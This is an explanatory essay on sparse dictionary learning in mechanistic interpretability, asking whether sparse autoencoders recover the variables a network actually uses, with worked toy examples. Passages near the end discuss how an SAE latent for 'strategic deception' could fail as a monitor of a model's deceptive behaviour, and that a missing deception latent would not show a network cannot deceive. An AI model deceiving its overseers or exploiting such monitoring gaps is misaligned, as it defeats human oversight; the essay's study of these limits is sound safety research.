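# Do sparse dictionaries miss the features that training objectives create in neural networks?

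## Networks, features and sparse dictionaries

Sparse dictionary learning is a way to describe what happens inside a trained neural network. A researcher records the network's internal numbers on many inputs, then fits a long list of directions so that adding a few of them together roughly reproduces the numbers for any one input. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something the network has learned to track, such as a language, a landmark or a bug in a piece of code. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, called this the most popular family of methods for taking networks apart without labelled examples. But the network and the dictionary are optimised separately, for different goals, so it is an open question how closely the directions match what the network has learned.

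### How a transformer turns text into predictions

A neural network is a series of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of adjustable numbers called weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the result on. The numbers that a layer computes for a given input are called its activations. A list of activations is a vector, which can be pictured as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number in the list.

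Most language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a starting vector for each one. From then on every token position carries a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to:

h_new = h_old + a + m

Here a is the output of the attention part of the layer, which moves information between token positions, and m is the output of the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. Gaperon, the model examined in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers.

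The MLP computes a longer list of numbers, σ(W_in h + b_in), called neurons, where σ is a nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) notes that an MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. It also points out that the stream has no preferred axes, because one could rotate it, and every matrix that touches it to match, without changing the network's behaviour. So there is no reason to expect the 17th number in the stream to mean anything. The neurons do have preferred axes, because σ acts on each of them separately.

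Training sets the weights to reduce a loss. For a language model, the loss is usually next-token prediction error, −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigned to the actual next token. The loss is about 0.69 when p is 0.5 and about 0.11 when p is 0.9. Gradient descent computes whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this over a huge body of text. The loss depends on the activations only through the final probabilities, so no term in it specifies what a middle layer should contain. A trained network's internal variables are there because they helped lower the loss or were side effects of something that did.

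### Why neurons looked like the wrong unit

When researchers look for those variables in single neurons, they find some neurons with a clear meaning. Many others, called polysemantic neurons, respond to things that seem unrelated. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, mention a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. They found another in their own small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

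The loss itself can favour this, so it need not be a defect of training. In an example from Bricken and colleagues, a network has one neuron, which either fires or does not, and the text contains four equally common features, A, B, C and D, which never occur together and each have their own correct next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the network predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its prediction evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on either A or B, the network always splits its prediction evenly between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The neuron that fires on two features gives the lower loss, so training will tend to produce it.

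In the early 2020s, examples like these led researchers to look for units other than neurons. But Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, argues that neurons are a better basis for interpretation than most of the field has assumed.

### Features as directions

If a variable need not sit on one neuron, it can sit on a combination of them. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network stores each meaningful property, or feature, as a direction in activation space. Sharkey and colleagues break this into two claims: when several features are present their vectors add up, and the more intense a feature is, the longer its vector. With strengths x₁, x₂ and so on, and directions W₁, W₂ and so on, the activation vector is

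x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

Only this last step has to be linear; the network may compute x₁ from the text nonlinearly. Word vectors are the classic illustration of features as directions: subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen". There is also a practical reason to expect directions, since layers multiply their input by matrices, and a single row of a matrix can measure how far a vector extends along a direction.

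The hypothesis has a weak version (some features are directions) and a strong one (all of them are). Sharkey and colleagues cite work showing that the strong version is false for some models, while the weak one has considerable support.

### More features than dimensions

A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model can presumably use far more features than that. The superposition hypothesis is that networks fit in the extra features by letting their directions overlap slightly. This overlap causes interference, so when one feature is on, others appear to be slightly on as well. Interference stays low if the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs.

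Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tried this out on networks small enough to understand completely. The input x is a list of made-up features, each of them zero most of the time. The network has to squeeze the list into fewer dimensions and then restore it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. The loss is the squared error on each feature, weighted by the importance the experimenters assign to that feature.

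For example, a network can represent three features in two dimensions using directions 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), with b set to zero. If only the first feature is on, at strength 1, then h = (1, 0). The dot products of h with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, so the network recovers 1, 0, 0. If the first two features are both on at strength 1, then h = (0.5, 0.87) and the network recovers 0.5, 0.5, 0, so each comes back at half strength. If all three are on at strength 1, they cancel and the network recovers 0, 0, 0.

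How much this matters depends on how often features occur together. If each is on for 5% of inputs, independently and always at strength 1, the triangle has an average squared error of about 0.004. Giving two features a dimension each and dropping the third produces an error of nearly 0.05, roughly twelve times as much. If the features were on all the time, the triangle would be useless. Elhage and colleagues describe the equilateral triangle as the best arrangement for three equally important, equally sparse features. They also show that the ReLU is essential, because without it negative overlaps add as much error as positive ones, and a network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

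In the toy experiments of Elhage and colleagues, an extra feature could get its own dimension, share one, or not be learned. The outcome depended on how sparse the features were and how much weight the loss gave the extra one, and it changed abruptly as these varied. The training objective therefore determines whether the network has a feature at all in this toy setting, but Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Superposition is also not the only source of polysemantic neurons. The neuron that fires on both A and B is polysemantic because merging the two features gives a better prediction in that case.

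### The sparse autoencoder

If a layer holds thousands of features in overlapping directions, older techniques such as principal component analysis cannot recover them, because they never return more directions than the layer has dimensions. Sparsity can help because, although countless combinations of a long list of directions add up to any given vector, far fewer use only a handful of those directions.

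A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that searches for such combinations. It takes an activation vector x and computes

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line, the encoder, produces one number for each latent, that is, for each entry in the dictionary. The second line, the decoder, multiplies each latent's number by that latent's direction, which is a column of W_dec, and adds up the results to get the reconstruction x̂. The columns of W_dec are the dictionary, and there are usually many more of them than x has dimensions. Researchers record activations from a finished network, leave its weights alone, and train the SAE by gradient descent to lower

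loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(z)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. S(z) is a penalty on activity in z, and λ sets the trade-off between reconstruction error and the sparsity of z. This loss is the dictionary objective. L0 is the average number of active latents per input.

The main variants differ in the function f, which decides which latents are active. In the ReLU version, which Bricken and colleagues used, a latent is active whenever its pre-activation (the encoder output before f) is positive. Training penalizes the sum of the latents' values (the L1 penalty) instead of the number of active latents, because that number changes in jumps and gives gradient descent no useful gradient. L1 reduces the value of every active latent as well as the number of active latents, which makes reconstructions too small.

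*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) avoids the penalty. Its TopK version keeps the K largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero, so L0 is K by construction. The third version, JumpReLU, comes from *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024). Each latent has its own learned threshold θ; below θ it is off, and above θ its value passes through unchanged. The penalty is the count of active latents itself, and training estimates the missing slope from pre-activations close to a threshold. As a result, the sparsity penalty adjusts only the thresholds, and reconstruction error alone determines the directions.

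Suppose a small dictionary has three latents in two dimensions, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder uses the same directions, and b_dec is zero. For the activation vector x = (2.0, 0.1), the pre-activations before any bias are 2.0, 0.1 and −1.28. The first latent clearly matters for this input, but the 0.1 on the second may be noise or interference. For x = (2.0, 1.0), the pre-activations are 2.0, 1.0 and −2.0, and the second latent clearly matters too.

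| Variant | z for x = (2.0, 0.1) | z for x = (2.0, 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, encoder biases −0.1 | (1.9, 0, 0) | (1.9, 0.9, 0) |
| TopK, K = 1 | (2.0, 0, 0) | (2.0, 0, 0) |
| JumpReLU, every θ = 0.5 | (2.0, 0, 0) | (2.0, 1.0, 0) |

The ReLU version needs a negative bias to set the stray 0.1 to zero, but that bias also makes the other activations too small. TopK gets the sizes right but drops the second latent from the second input, because K is 1. JumpReLU encodes both inputs correctly. The third latent is off in every case. It would be the only active latent for an input like (−1.2, −1.6), which positive amounts of the first two latents cannot produce.

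With λ = 0.1, keeping both latents for the first input gives a perfect reconstruction and a JumpReLU loss of 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. Dropping the second latent leaves a squared error of 0.01 and lowers the loss to 0.01 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.11. These losses would be the same even if a later layer of the network depended heavily on the second latent's contribution of 0.1.

In a dictionary of this kind, the values in z change with the input, but the directions stay fixed. Each latent has one direction, and the researcher chooses the number of latents before training. If the network represents something as a curved surface, or along a direction that shifts with the context, the dictionary can only approximate it with several straight pieces.

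### From a one-layer model to production models

In one of the papers that made the method popular, Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors, and concluded that the latents were easier to interpret than the neurons. They chose a simple encoder because a stronger algorithm might recover features that are present in the activations but that the network itself cannot access. An SAE is built much like an MLP layer, so it should be able to recover roughly the same features as the network.

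Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in images as well as text, although the SAE was trained only on text. In the same year, Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which applies JumpReLU SAEs to the Qwen3 models, still uses the squared error and L0 penalty that JumpReLU SAEs used in 2024.

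Probes serve as a check on dictionaries. A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained on activations to predict a labelled property, such as whether a sentence is in French. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about that property, but Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes pick up correlations and not necessarily variables that the network uses.

An intervention is a change that a researcher makes to activations or weights during a run to see how it affects the output. Templeton and colleagues, for instance, turned single latents up or down and checked whether the model's text changed as they expected from their interpretation of the latent.

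Bricken and colleagues stated that they fitted their dictionary without using the directions' effects on the model's output, which they held back as a test. None of the three losses above uses those effects. Gradient descent on the training objective left the network with whatever variables lowered its prediction error. The dictionary is trained to find directions that reconstruct the network's activations using only a few latents at a time. Does it recover the variables the network learned, and if not, what does it miss?

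## What counts as a feature of the model, and what it is to miss one

A dictionary can reproduce a layer's activations accurately and still misrepresent how the network uses them. Bilal Chughtai and Lucius Bushnaq made this criticism while at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. They distinguish features of the activations from features of the model.

A feature of the activations is a pattern that helps describe the numbers at a layer, whether or not the network uses it. Chughtai and Bushnaq suggest looking for the set of features that describes the activations in the fewest bits. A feature of the model is a variable that the network uses in its later computation. To find these, they suggest drawing the network as a causal graph, where each node is a feature and an edge joins two features when one helps compute the other. The features of the model are the ones that make this graph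 simplest, with few edges and separate clusters of nodes for separate jobs.

Suppose a layer represents objects that are red or blue, and square or circular. In one network, the next layer has two circuits (parts that each do one job): one responds to colour and the other to shape. In another network, the next layer has four circuits, each storing a fact about one combination, such as red squares. The number of edges depends on which nodes the researcher draws:

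| Nodes in the graph | Colour circuit and shape circuit | One circuit per combination |
|---|---|---|
| Red, blue, square, circle | 4 edges | 8 edges |
| Red square, blue square, red circle, blue circle | 8 edges | 4 edges |

Both networks could have identical activations at the first of these layers. They have different features only because their later layers do different things. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) calls dictionary entries "latents" because researchers still have to show that the entries are the model's features.

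A network may also need the same information in two forms at once. In another of Bushnaq's examples, a language model represents 1,000 animals in a 50-dimensional subspace of its activations, whose dimensions stand for attributes such as size and furriness. Some circuits look up facts about elephants, while others read only size, which matters for houses too. If we describe the network with animals as the nodes, the size circuit has 1,000 edges. If we use attributes instead, the elephant circuit has 50. The activation vector can be written as a sum of animals or as a sum of attributes, but not as the sum of both, because that would count everything twice. So no single dictionary can have all 1,050 variables as the values of its latents. Some readers objected that "elephant" is just a bundle of attributes and that the attributes are the real features, but the elephant circuit would still have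 50 edges.

### Three premises and three ways to miss

The argument that dictionaries miss what training created has three premises:

1. Training keeps the variables that lower the training loss, in whatever form the later layers need.
2. Researchers fit a dictionary by other criteria, namely accurate reconstruction and few active latents.
3. Where these criteria favour different variables, the dictionary will omit, fragment or mismatch some of the network's own.

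Training plausibly keeps useful variables, along with some by-products. An ordinary SAE is built to find a sparse, accurate description of the network's activations. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) warns that SAE results therefore reflect assumptions built into the tool as well as the network's behaviour. The main dispute is over how often the training objective and the SAE objective favour different variables. If the sparsest accurate description nearly always uses the network's own variables, the difference between the objectives hardly matters.

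A dictionary omits a variable when none of its latents carries it, so the variable stays in the reconstruction error. A JumpReLU SAE, for instance, can lower its loss by dropping a small contribution that a later layer depends on. Researchers can look for omissions by running the network on reconstructions instead of the original activations. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test on GPT-2 small in which this substitution lowered performance by 10% with SAEs trained on task-specific data and by 40% with SAEs trained on the full range of text, so the later layers evidently used something that the reconstructions lacked.

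Fragmentation means that a variable is split across several latents, and no single latent represents all of it. The L1 penalty does nothing to prevent this, as Christopher Potts points out in *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), his annotated song about interpretability research. The penalty is the same for one latent with value 1 as for two latents with the same direction and value 0.5 each.

Mismatch means that the latents carry the information but divide it differently than the later layers do. For example, a dictionary might have a latent for red squares when the network reads colour and shape separately. Mismatch differs from fragmentation, where the pieces add up to one variable and nothing else, because a mismatched latent mixes parts of several variables or has boundaries where the network's variables have none.

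Running the network on a dictionary's reconstructions reveals only what the dictionary leaves out. A perfect reconstruction gives the same output as the original activations, no matter how badly the latents divide them up.

### Structure that the network ignores

Chughtai and Bushnaq support their case with four thought experiments. In the simplest, a network computes something from two numbers. Every pair in the data lies on a complicated curve, but the network treats the two numbers as unrelated. A researcher who studied the activations would find the curve and might think the network had learned it. Real data contains far more relationships of this kind than a finite network could use, and many show up in the activations because activations are functions of the input.

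A latent for a piece of this curve counts as an extra feature rather than a missed one. But a dictionary has a fixed number of latents, so each one that describes unused structure leaves one fewer for the variables the network uses.

Critics reply that interventions can distinguish structure that a network uses from structure it doesn't. Suppose that y = x² throughout the data and that the network computes x + y. Moving the activations from (2, 4) to (2, 5) takes them off the curve, and the output rises from 6 to 7, just as it would if there were no curve, so the network doesn't use the curve. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) argues similarly that SAE latents probably capture genuine computational structure, since they causally affect a network's behaviour.

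Interventions work well enough for the curve, but an effect on the output is weak evidence that a latent matches one of the network's variables. Suppose a network reads "red" and "square" along two perpendicular directions, and a latent points halfway between them. Pushing the activations one unit along the latent raises both readings by 0.71. The output changes, even though no later layer reads that combination as a single variable.

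An intervention can also have the intended effect for the wrong reason. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows this for activation patching, which copies part of an activation vector from one run into another. In a made-up example, the vector has two numbers. The first is 1 for French text and −1 for English, but no later layer reads it. The second is 0 on all ordinary text, but the network would write French if it were positive. A researcher who suspects the direction (1, 1) copies the component along it from a French run, (1, 0), into an English run, (−1, 0). The result is (0, 1), and the network writes French. The network seems to track language with this direction, but it never uses the direction on ordinary text.

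### One curve, divided in two ways

Suppose that the network does encode a continuous variable along a curve in a ten-dimensional activation space. Researchers call a curve or surface used this way a feature manifold. An SAE with 500 latents might assign each latent a short segment of the curve. The network may treat the same curve as 100 sparse directions, which are coarser than the SAE's in most places but finer in a few that matter for later layers.

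Suppose the network has 80 of its 100 directions in one tenth of the curve and the other 20 in the rest. An SAE with 500 evenly spaced latents has 50 in that tenth and 450 elsewhere. Even with five times as many latents as the network has directions, the SAE is too coarse where the later layers need detail, while elsewhere it has more than 20 latents per direction. The activations alone don't show which tenth is important, because that depends on how later layers use it.

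If the later layers instead read position along the curve as one continuous quantity, the 500 latents would be a mismatch, because each would be only a fragment of that quantity. Chughtai and Bushnaq report that SAEs trained on the input to GPT-2 small's first layer find a set of latents like this for a curve that encodes a token's position in the text.

### Colour, shape and the sparsest description

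Suppose again that later layers read colour and shape separately. A dictionary with four latents can describe every object perfectly in two ways. It can have a latent for each combination, with one active at a time, or a latent for each colour and each shape, with two active at a time. Both have zero reconstruction error, so only the sparsity penalty separates them. A penalty on the number of active latents is lower for the combinations, and so is an L1 penalty. If the colour and shape directions have length 1 and are at right angles, a combination's latent has a value of √2, about 1.41, while the values of the two separate latents add up to 2.

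The preference can reverse when more than one value of each factor is active at once. Suppose two factors each have n possible values, of which k are active on any input. A composed dictionary has n² latents, one for every pair of values. If each latent is active whenever both of its values are, L0 is k². A factored dictionary has 2n latents and an L0 of 2k.

| Active values per factor (k) | L0, composed (k²) | L0, factored (2k) | Sparser |
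|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | Composed |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | Tie |
| 3 | 9 | 6 | Factored |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | Factored |

If two factors have nine values each, with three active in each, a composed dictionary needs 81 latents and has an L0 of 9, while a factored one needs 18 and has an L0 of 6. Chughtai and Bushnaq therefore accept that a well-tuned SAE will sometimes find the separate factors. But the lower L0 doesn't show that the network uses the factors separately, because its later layers might have a circuit for each of the 81 pairs.

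The two networks in the first table show why counting active latents can't settle this. Their activations are identical, so an SAE would get the same training data from both and could return the same dictionary for both, which would have to be wrong about at least one of them. In both networks, the vectors for a red square and a blue circle add up to the same total as those for a blue square and a red circle. Some critics object that a researcher could notice the factors from this pattern without looking at later layers, but the pattern is also present in the network that has a circuit for each combination.

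Under some conditions, only one dictionary fits the activations efficiently. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that every activation vector is exactly a sum of at most K features from a fixed list, with directions distinct enough that the features can be read back from the sum. They also assume that every combination of K features occurs, at sufficiently varied strengths. They then prove that no other dictionary with sufficiently distinct directions can describe the activations exactly with a smaller maximum number of active features. A dictionary with fewer entries would need at least twice as many active features on some inputs. The paper also derives conditions under which an SAE too small for the whole list still recovers the most common features in its training data.

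Colour and shape violate these assumptions, because nothing is both red and blue. Peng and colleagues also point out that no dictionary could separate two features that always occur together. Potts doubts that real networks meet the conditions for a unique solution. Without those conditions, more than one set of latents can give perfect reconstruction at the same level of sparsity.

Peng and colleagues tested their theory on two real embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the latents in the 4,096-latent SAEs had matches in all five larger sizes. SAEs trained on different datasets shared between 26% and 59% of their latents, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis. These results are good evidence that SAEs find stable structure in activations, but weaker evidence that they find features of the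 model, because an embedding is the network's final output and no later layer uses it.

### A layer that computes x squared

In the last of the four thought experiments, the trouble comes more from reconstruction than from sparsity. An MLP layer with ten neurons has to approximate x² for an input number x. The neurons can compute ReLU(x), ReLU(x − 1) and so on up to ReLU(x − 9), and the output can be the first neuron plus twice each of the others. This output equals x² at every whole number from 0 to 10 and is linear in between. For x = 3, the activations are (3, 2, 1, 0, …) and the output is 3 + 4 + 2 = 9.

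The output depends on only one direction in this ten-dimensional space, (1, 2, 2, …, 2). Changing the activations to (5, 1, 1, 0, …) leaves the output at 9, while changing them to (3, 3, 1, 0, …) raises it to 11. The squared reconstruction error is 5 for the harmless change and 1 for the harmful one, so the dictionary objective penalises the harmless change five times as heavily.

An SAE trained on this layer would divide up the bent line that the activations trace as x varies. Probably no single latent would represent x², although several together would, so this is fragmentation.

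In such a small network, a researcher could read the important direction directly from the output weights. Chughtai and Bushnaq therefore describe a larger version, in which 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 functions and write the results to a residual stream of 10,000 dimensions. Each function needs ten neurons, so each neuron takes part in 20 functions on average, and the important directions are no longer obvious from the weights. An SAE's latents might still look meaningful, because many of them would tend to fire on inputs that require one particular function. A researcher could easily take them for the network's own variables.

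One reply is that such latents would at least fire when the network needs x², and a researcher could then find x² itself in the later computation. A transcoder, a dictionary that predicts a layer's output from its input, might do this. Chughtai and Bushnaq doubt that existing transcoders solve the whole problem. They also think that anyone who gives this reply concedes their point, since they are criticising methods that use one layer's activations in isolation. They favour using information from several layers or from the weights. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) lists several recent methods that decompose the weights.

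### Whether a readable description is enough

Other defenders of dictionaries accept that mismatches happen but doubt that they matter much. A researcher can still learn from latents for red squares and red circles that the network represents colour and shape, and can add up the latents' effects on a later variable to get the effect of red. On this view, a network doesn't compute in human concepts, so any description of it is a translation, and a readable translation is valuable even if the network divides things differently.

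Chughtai and Bushnaq answer that the same argument would justify using raw neurons. Unlike SAEs, the neurons in a layer describe its activations without error, and every linear feature of the model is some combination of neurons. The whole purpose of a decomposition is to work out which combinations the later layers use. The defenders respond that people can read "red square" but usually can't read a list of raw neuron values, so the dictionary already does part of that task.

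This response is fair if the aim is to find out which concepts a network represents, but less convincing if the aim is to predict how the network will handle new inputs. A network that reads colour separately will treat a red triangle it has not seen before as red, but none of the four latents for combinations represents red triangles.

Stefan Heimersheim, another interpretability researcher, describes a case where this would matter. Suppose an SAE trained on a language model playing the board game Risk and the computer game Civilization has a latent for strategic deception. The model instead uses a broader variable for power dynamics, and the deceptive moves in these two games happen to cluster along one direction. Someone who used the latent to monitor the model would miss deception that comes from the same variable in other settings.

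Heimersheim worries more generally that SAEs recover features of the dataset. If a language model had never seen Wikipedia, an SAE trained on its activations for text that included Wikipedia would probably still have a latent for Wikipedia's citation style. The latent would help with reconstruction, even though nothing in the model's training would have rewarded a dedicated direction for that style. He is concerned about latents that exist only because something is common in the SAE's training data, and doesn't mind if an SAE lacks a latent for something absent from that data.

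His proposed test is whether a researcher, without using the dataset, can tell five real latents from five made-up ones with similar properties. This is easy in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, because the weights visibly line up with the feature directions. For language models, a rougher check is to randomise a network's weights and train an SAE on the randomised network, since any structure it finds can't come from training. When researchers tried this on Pythia-70m, a small language model, they got mostly latents with no obvious pattern, plus some that fired on a single token. The latents from the trained network looked much better. So the data alone doesn't explain everything SAEs find, but this doesn't show that any particular latent is a variable the network uses.

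### The strong feature hypothesis

The argument so far depends on a network having its own set of features, which a dictionary either matches or misses. Lewis Smith, a researcher on Google DeepMind's interpretability team, questions this assumption in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. The hypothesis combines the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis (all features are directions) with the claim that each direction has a meaning people can understand in isolation. If both were true, a long enough catalogue of directions would completely describe the network. Smith opens with a passage in which Elhage and colleagues imagine an ideal image classifier whose neurons each respond to one visual feature, such as the colour red or a dog's snout.

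Smith accepts the weak version but gives several reasons to doubt the stronger one. One is that more latents do not necessarily give a better list of features. A network that represents three colours and three shapes separately has six features, but a large enough SAE could learn nine latents, one for each combination. In the limit, it could have a latent for every data point. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* reaches a similar conclusion mathematically: widening an SAE refines its categories until every distinct direction in the data has its own latent.

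Another reason is that some variables may not correspond to anything in the network's input or output. A program that repeats a step ten times keeps a counter, and a network might do something similar. A researcher who looked only at the texts that activate the counter's latent would struggle to interpret it, because it makes sense only as part of the procedure that uses it.

Smith also argues that a network can contain knowledge that none of its variables represent. He takes this idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called such knowledge tacit. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. If it picks one move over another because a very deep search gave better results on average, the system represents the decision somewhere but may not represent the reasons for it. A language model's knowledge of how a knight moves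 could similarly consist of many small circuits and rules of thumb, with no direction that represents the rule.

A dictionary that leaves out tacit knowledge has not missed a feature in the sense defined here, because tacit knowledge has no variable for a latent to represent. A dictionary could match every variable that the network reads and still leave out much of what the network can do. Smith thinks this matters most for the hope of proving a network safe by listing and checking all its features. A latent for deception would be useful evidence that a network represents deception, but its absence from the catalogue would not show that the network can't deceive.

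## How the training objective shapes what a network represents

The first premise of the argument is that training keeps the variables that lower the training loss. We can check this by hand in very small networks, where it mostly holds. But activations also contain variables that no later layer uses, and a variable's share of the activation variance doesn't reliably indicate how much the loss depends on it.

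### A useful input with little variance

Suppose a network has two uncorrelated inputs, each with a mean of zero. The input x₁ has a variance of 100 and no bearing on the target. The input x₂ has a variance of only 1, but the target y is equal to x₂. The network has two layers, no nonlinear function and a single hidden unit h:

h = ax₁ + bx₂

ŷ = ch

If the loss is half the squared error, its average is

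½[100a²c² + (bc − 1)²]

With very small steps, gradient descent changes the weights at these rates:

| Weight | Rate of change |
|---|---|
| a | −100ac² |
| b | c(1 − bc) |
| c | b(1 − bc) − 100a²c |

If all three weights start at 0.01, x₁ initially accounts for 99% of the hidden unit's variance. But x₂ correlates with the target, so b and c each grow at a rate close to the other's size, which makes them grow exponentially. Because x₁ has no correlation with the target, a only shrinks, and it shrinks faster as c rises. By the time b and c reach 0.5, a has shrunk more than a millionfold. Training ends with b and c close to 1 and a close to zero. The hidden unit then carries almost nothing but x₂, even though x₁ makes up 99% of the variance in the input.

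In a wider network, the amount of x₁ left in the hidden layer depends on the size of the starting weights, because training removes x₁ only from the direction that the output depends on. In every other direction, x₁ keeps its starting weight. With 100 hidden units and starting weights of about 0.01, the leftover x₁ has about as much variance as the learned x₂. With starting weights of about 0.001, it has about 1% as much.

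Minimising the loss does not by itself make a network discard irrelevant inputs. If the correct output depends only on x₂, a network with two hidden units could copy x₁ into one and x₂ into the other, read only the second, and never make an error. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) derives every minimum-loss solution for two-layer linear networks and shows that the same input-output function is compatible with almost arbitrary hidden activations. The solutions with the smallest weights do drop the irrelevant inputs. Braun and colleagues also found that robustness to noise in the weights favours solutions of this kind, while good performance on new data and robustness to noise in the inputs do not.

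They then trained a nonlinear network with 1,024 hidden neurons to classify handwritten digits, and altered its weights after training until a plot of the hidden activations for 1,024 images resembled a picture of two elephants. The network still gave each training image the same label as before. So the premise depends both on the loss and on how gradient descent reaches a solution, since it tends to reach the tidy solutions when it starts from small weights.

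### What a skip connection leaves behind

A transformer's layers add to the residual stream instead of replacing it. For example, suppose the stream starts as two numbers, (x₁, x₂), a layer can add to either number, and the output is r₁ times the first number plus r₂ times the second.

Reading x₁ only adds error, so training drives r₁ to zero. To remove x₁ from the stream, the layer would have to write −x₁ into it. But the gradient for the weight that does this shrinks to zero along with r₁, because the loss no longer depends on the first number in the stream. The network ends up predicting y perfectly from a stream in which 99% of the variance comes from an input it doesn't use. In an ordinary hidden layer, a penalty on large weights would gradually remove the leftover x₁. Here the penalty favors keeping x₁, because removing it requires a nonzero weight.

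In a real transformer, thousands of variables may have overlapping directions, and x₁ could interfere with some of them, so training could lower the loss by removing it. Still, the example shows that a large feature of the activations need not be a feature of the model, even when training has worked perfectly.

### Sines and cosines for modular addition

In both examples the useful variable was already an input, but training can also create variables that the input doesn't contain. Modular addition is a well-known case. The task is to add two whole numbers between 0 and p − 1 and give the remainder after dividing the sum by p, as with hours on a clock. The network receives the numbers as arbitrary tokens, so at the start of training it has no information that 5 comes after 4.

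Neel Nanda and colleagues reported in 2023 that a small transformer trained on this task, with p = 113, represents a number n by cos(wn) and sin(wn) for a few frequencies w. Each frequency is 2πk/p for some whole number k, so the numbers from 0 to 112 are evenly spaced around a circle at each frequency.

Sines and cosines are useful here because of two identities from trigonometry:

cos(w(m + n)) = cos(wm)cos(wn) − sin(wm)sin(wn)

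sin(w(m + n)) = sin(wm)cos(wn) + cos(wm)sin(wn)

The network can therefore find the position of the sum on the circle by multiplying and adding variables it already has for m and n. The remainder takes care of itself, because going once around the circle leads back to the same point. To score a possible answer q, the network can use a similar identity:

cos(w(m + n − q)) = cos(w(m + n))cos(wq) + sin(w(m + n))sin(wq)

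For any given q, cos(wq) and sin(wq) are constants, so the network's last matrix can compute this score as a weighted sum. The score is 1 for the correct answer and lower for every other answer.

On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, for example, 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150 degrees. They add up to 420 degrees, which is 60 degrees past a full turn, or 2 o'clock. The correct answer, 2, scores 1, while its neighbours, 1 and 3, each score 0.87. With p = 113, the neighbours of the correct answer would score 0.998, which is hard to distinguish from 1. Adding the scores from a second frequency, k = 50, gives the correct answer a total of 2 and its neighbours only 0.06. Some other wrong answers still score well at both frequencies, so it helps to use several frequencies.

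This is strong evidence for the premise because the inputs have no circular structure. If every pair of numbers is equally common, the inputs alone give no reason to put 4 next to 5 or 112 next to 0. The circle is useful only because of the answers that the training objective rewards.

### Beliefs about a hidden process

A language model learns to predict sequences. To study what this objective produces, researchers have used sequences from processes they understand completely. A hidden Markov process has a state that an observer can't see. The state changes at random from step to step and affects which token the process emits.

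An observer can do no better than track a belief state, which lists the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. Two histories that lead to the same belief state have the same probabilities for everything that comes next, so a predictor can ignore any other differences between them. With three hidden states, a belief state is three non-negative numbers that add up to 1, which makes it a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and the centre represents equal probability for all three. For any number of states, this shape is called a simplex.

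*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) trained small transformers on Mess3, a process with three states and three tokens. In one version, each state emits its own token 60% of the time and each of the other tokens 20% of the time. At every step, the process has a 70% chance of staying in its state and a 15% chance of moving to each of the others.

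An observer of this process starts with the belief (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). After seeing token A, the belief is (0.60, 0.20, 0.20). The process may then change state, so the belief becomes less certain, at (0.48, 0.26, 0.26), before the next token. Bayes' rule then gives (0.73, 0.13, 0.13) if that token is A again and (0.32, 0.51, 0.17) if it is B. The beliefs after all possible sequences form a fractal in the triangle.

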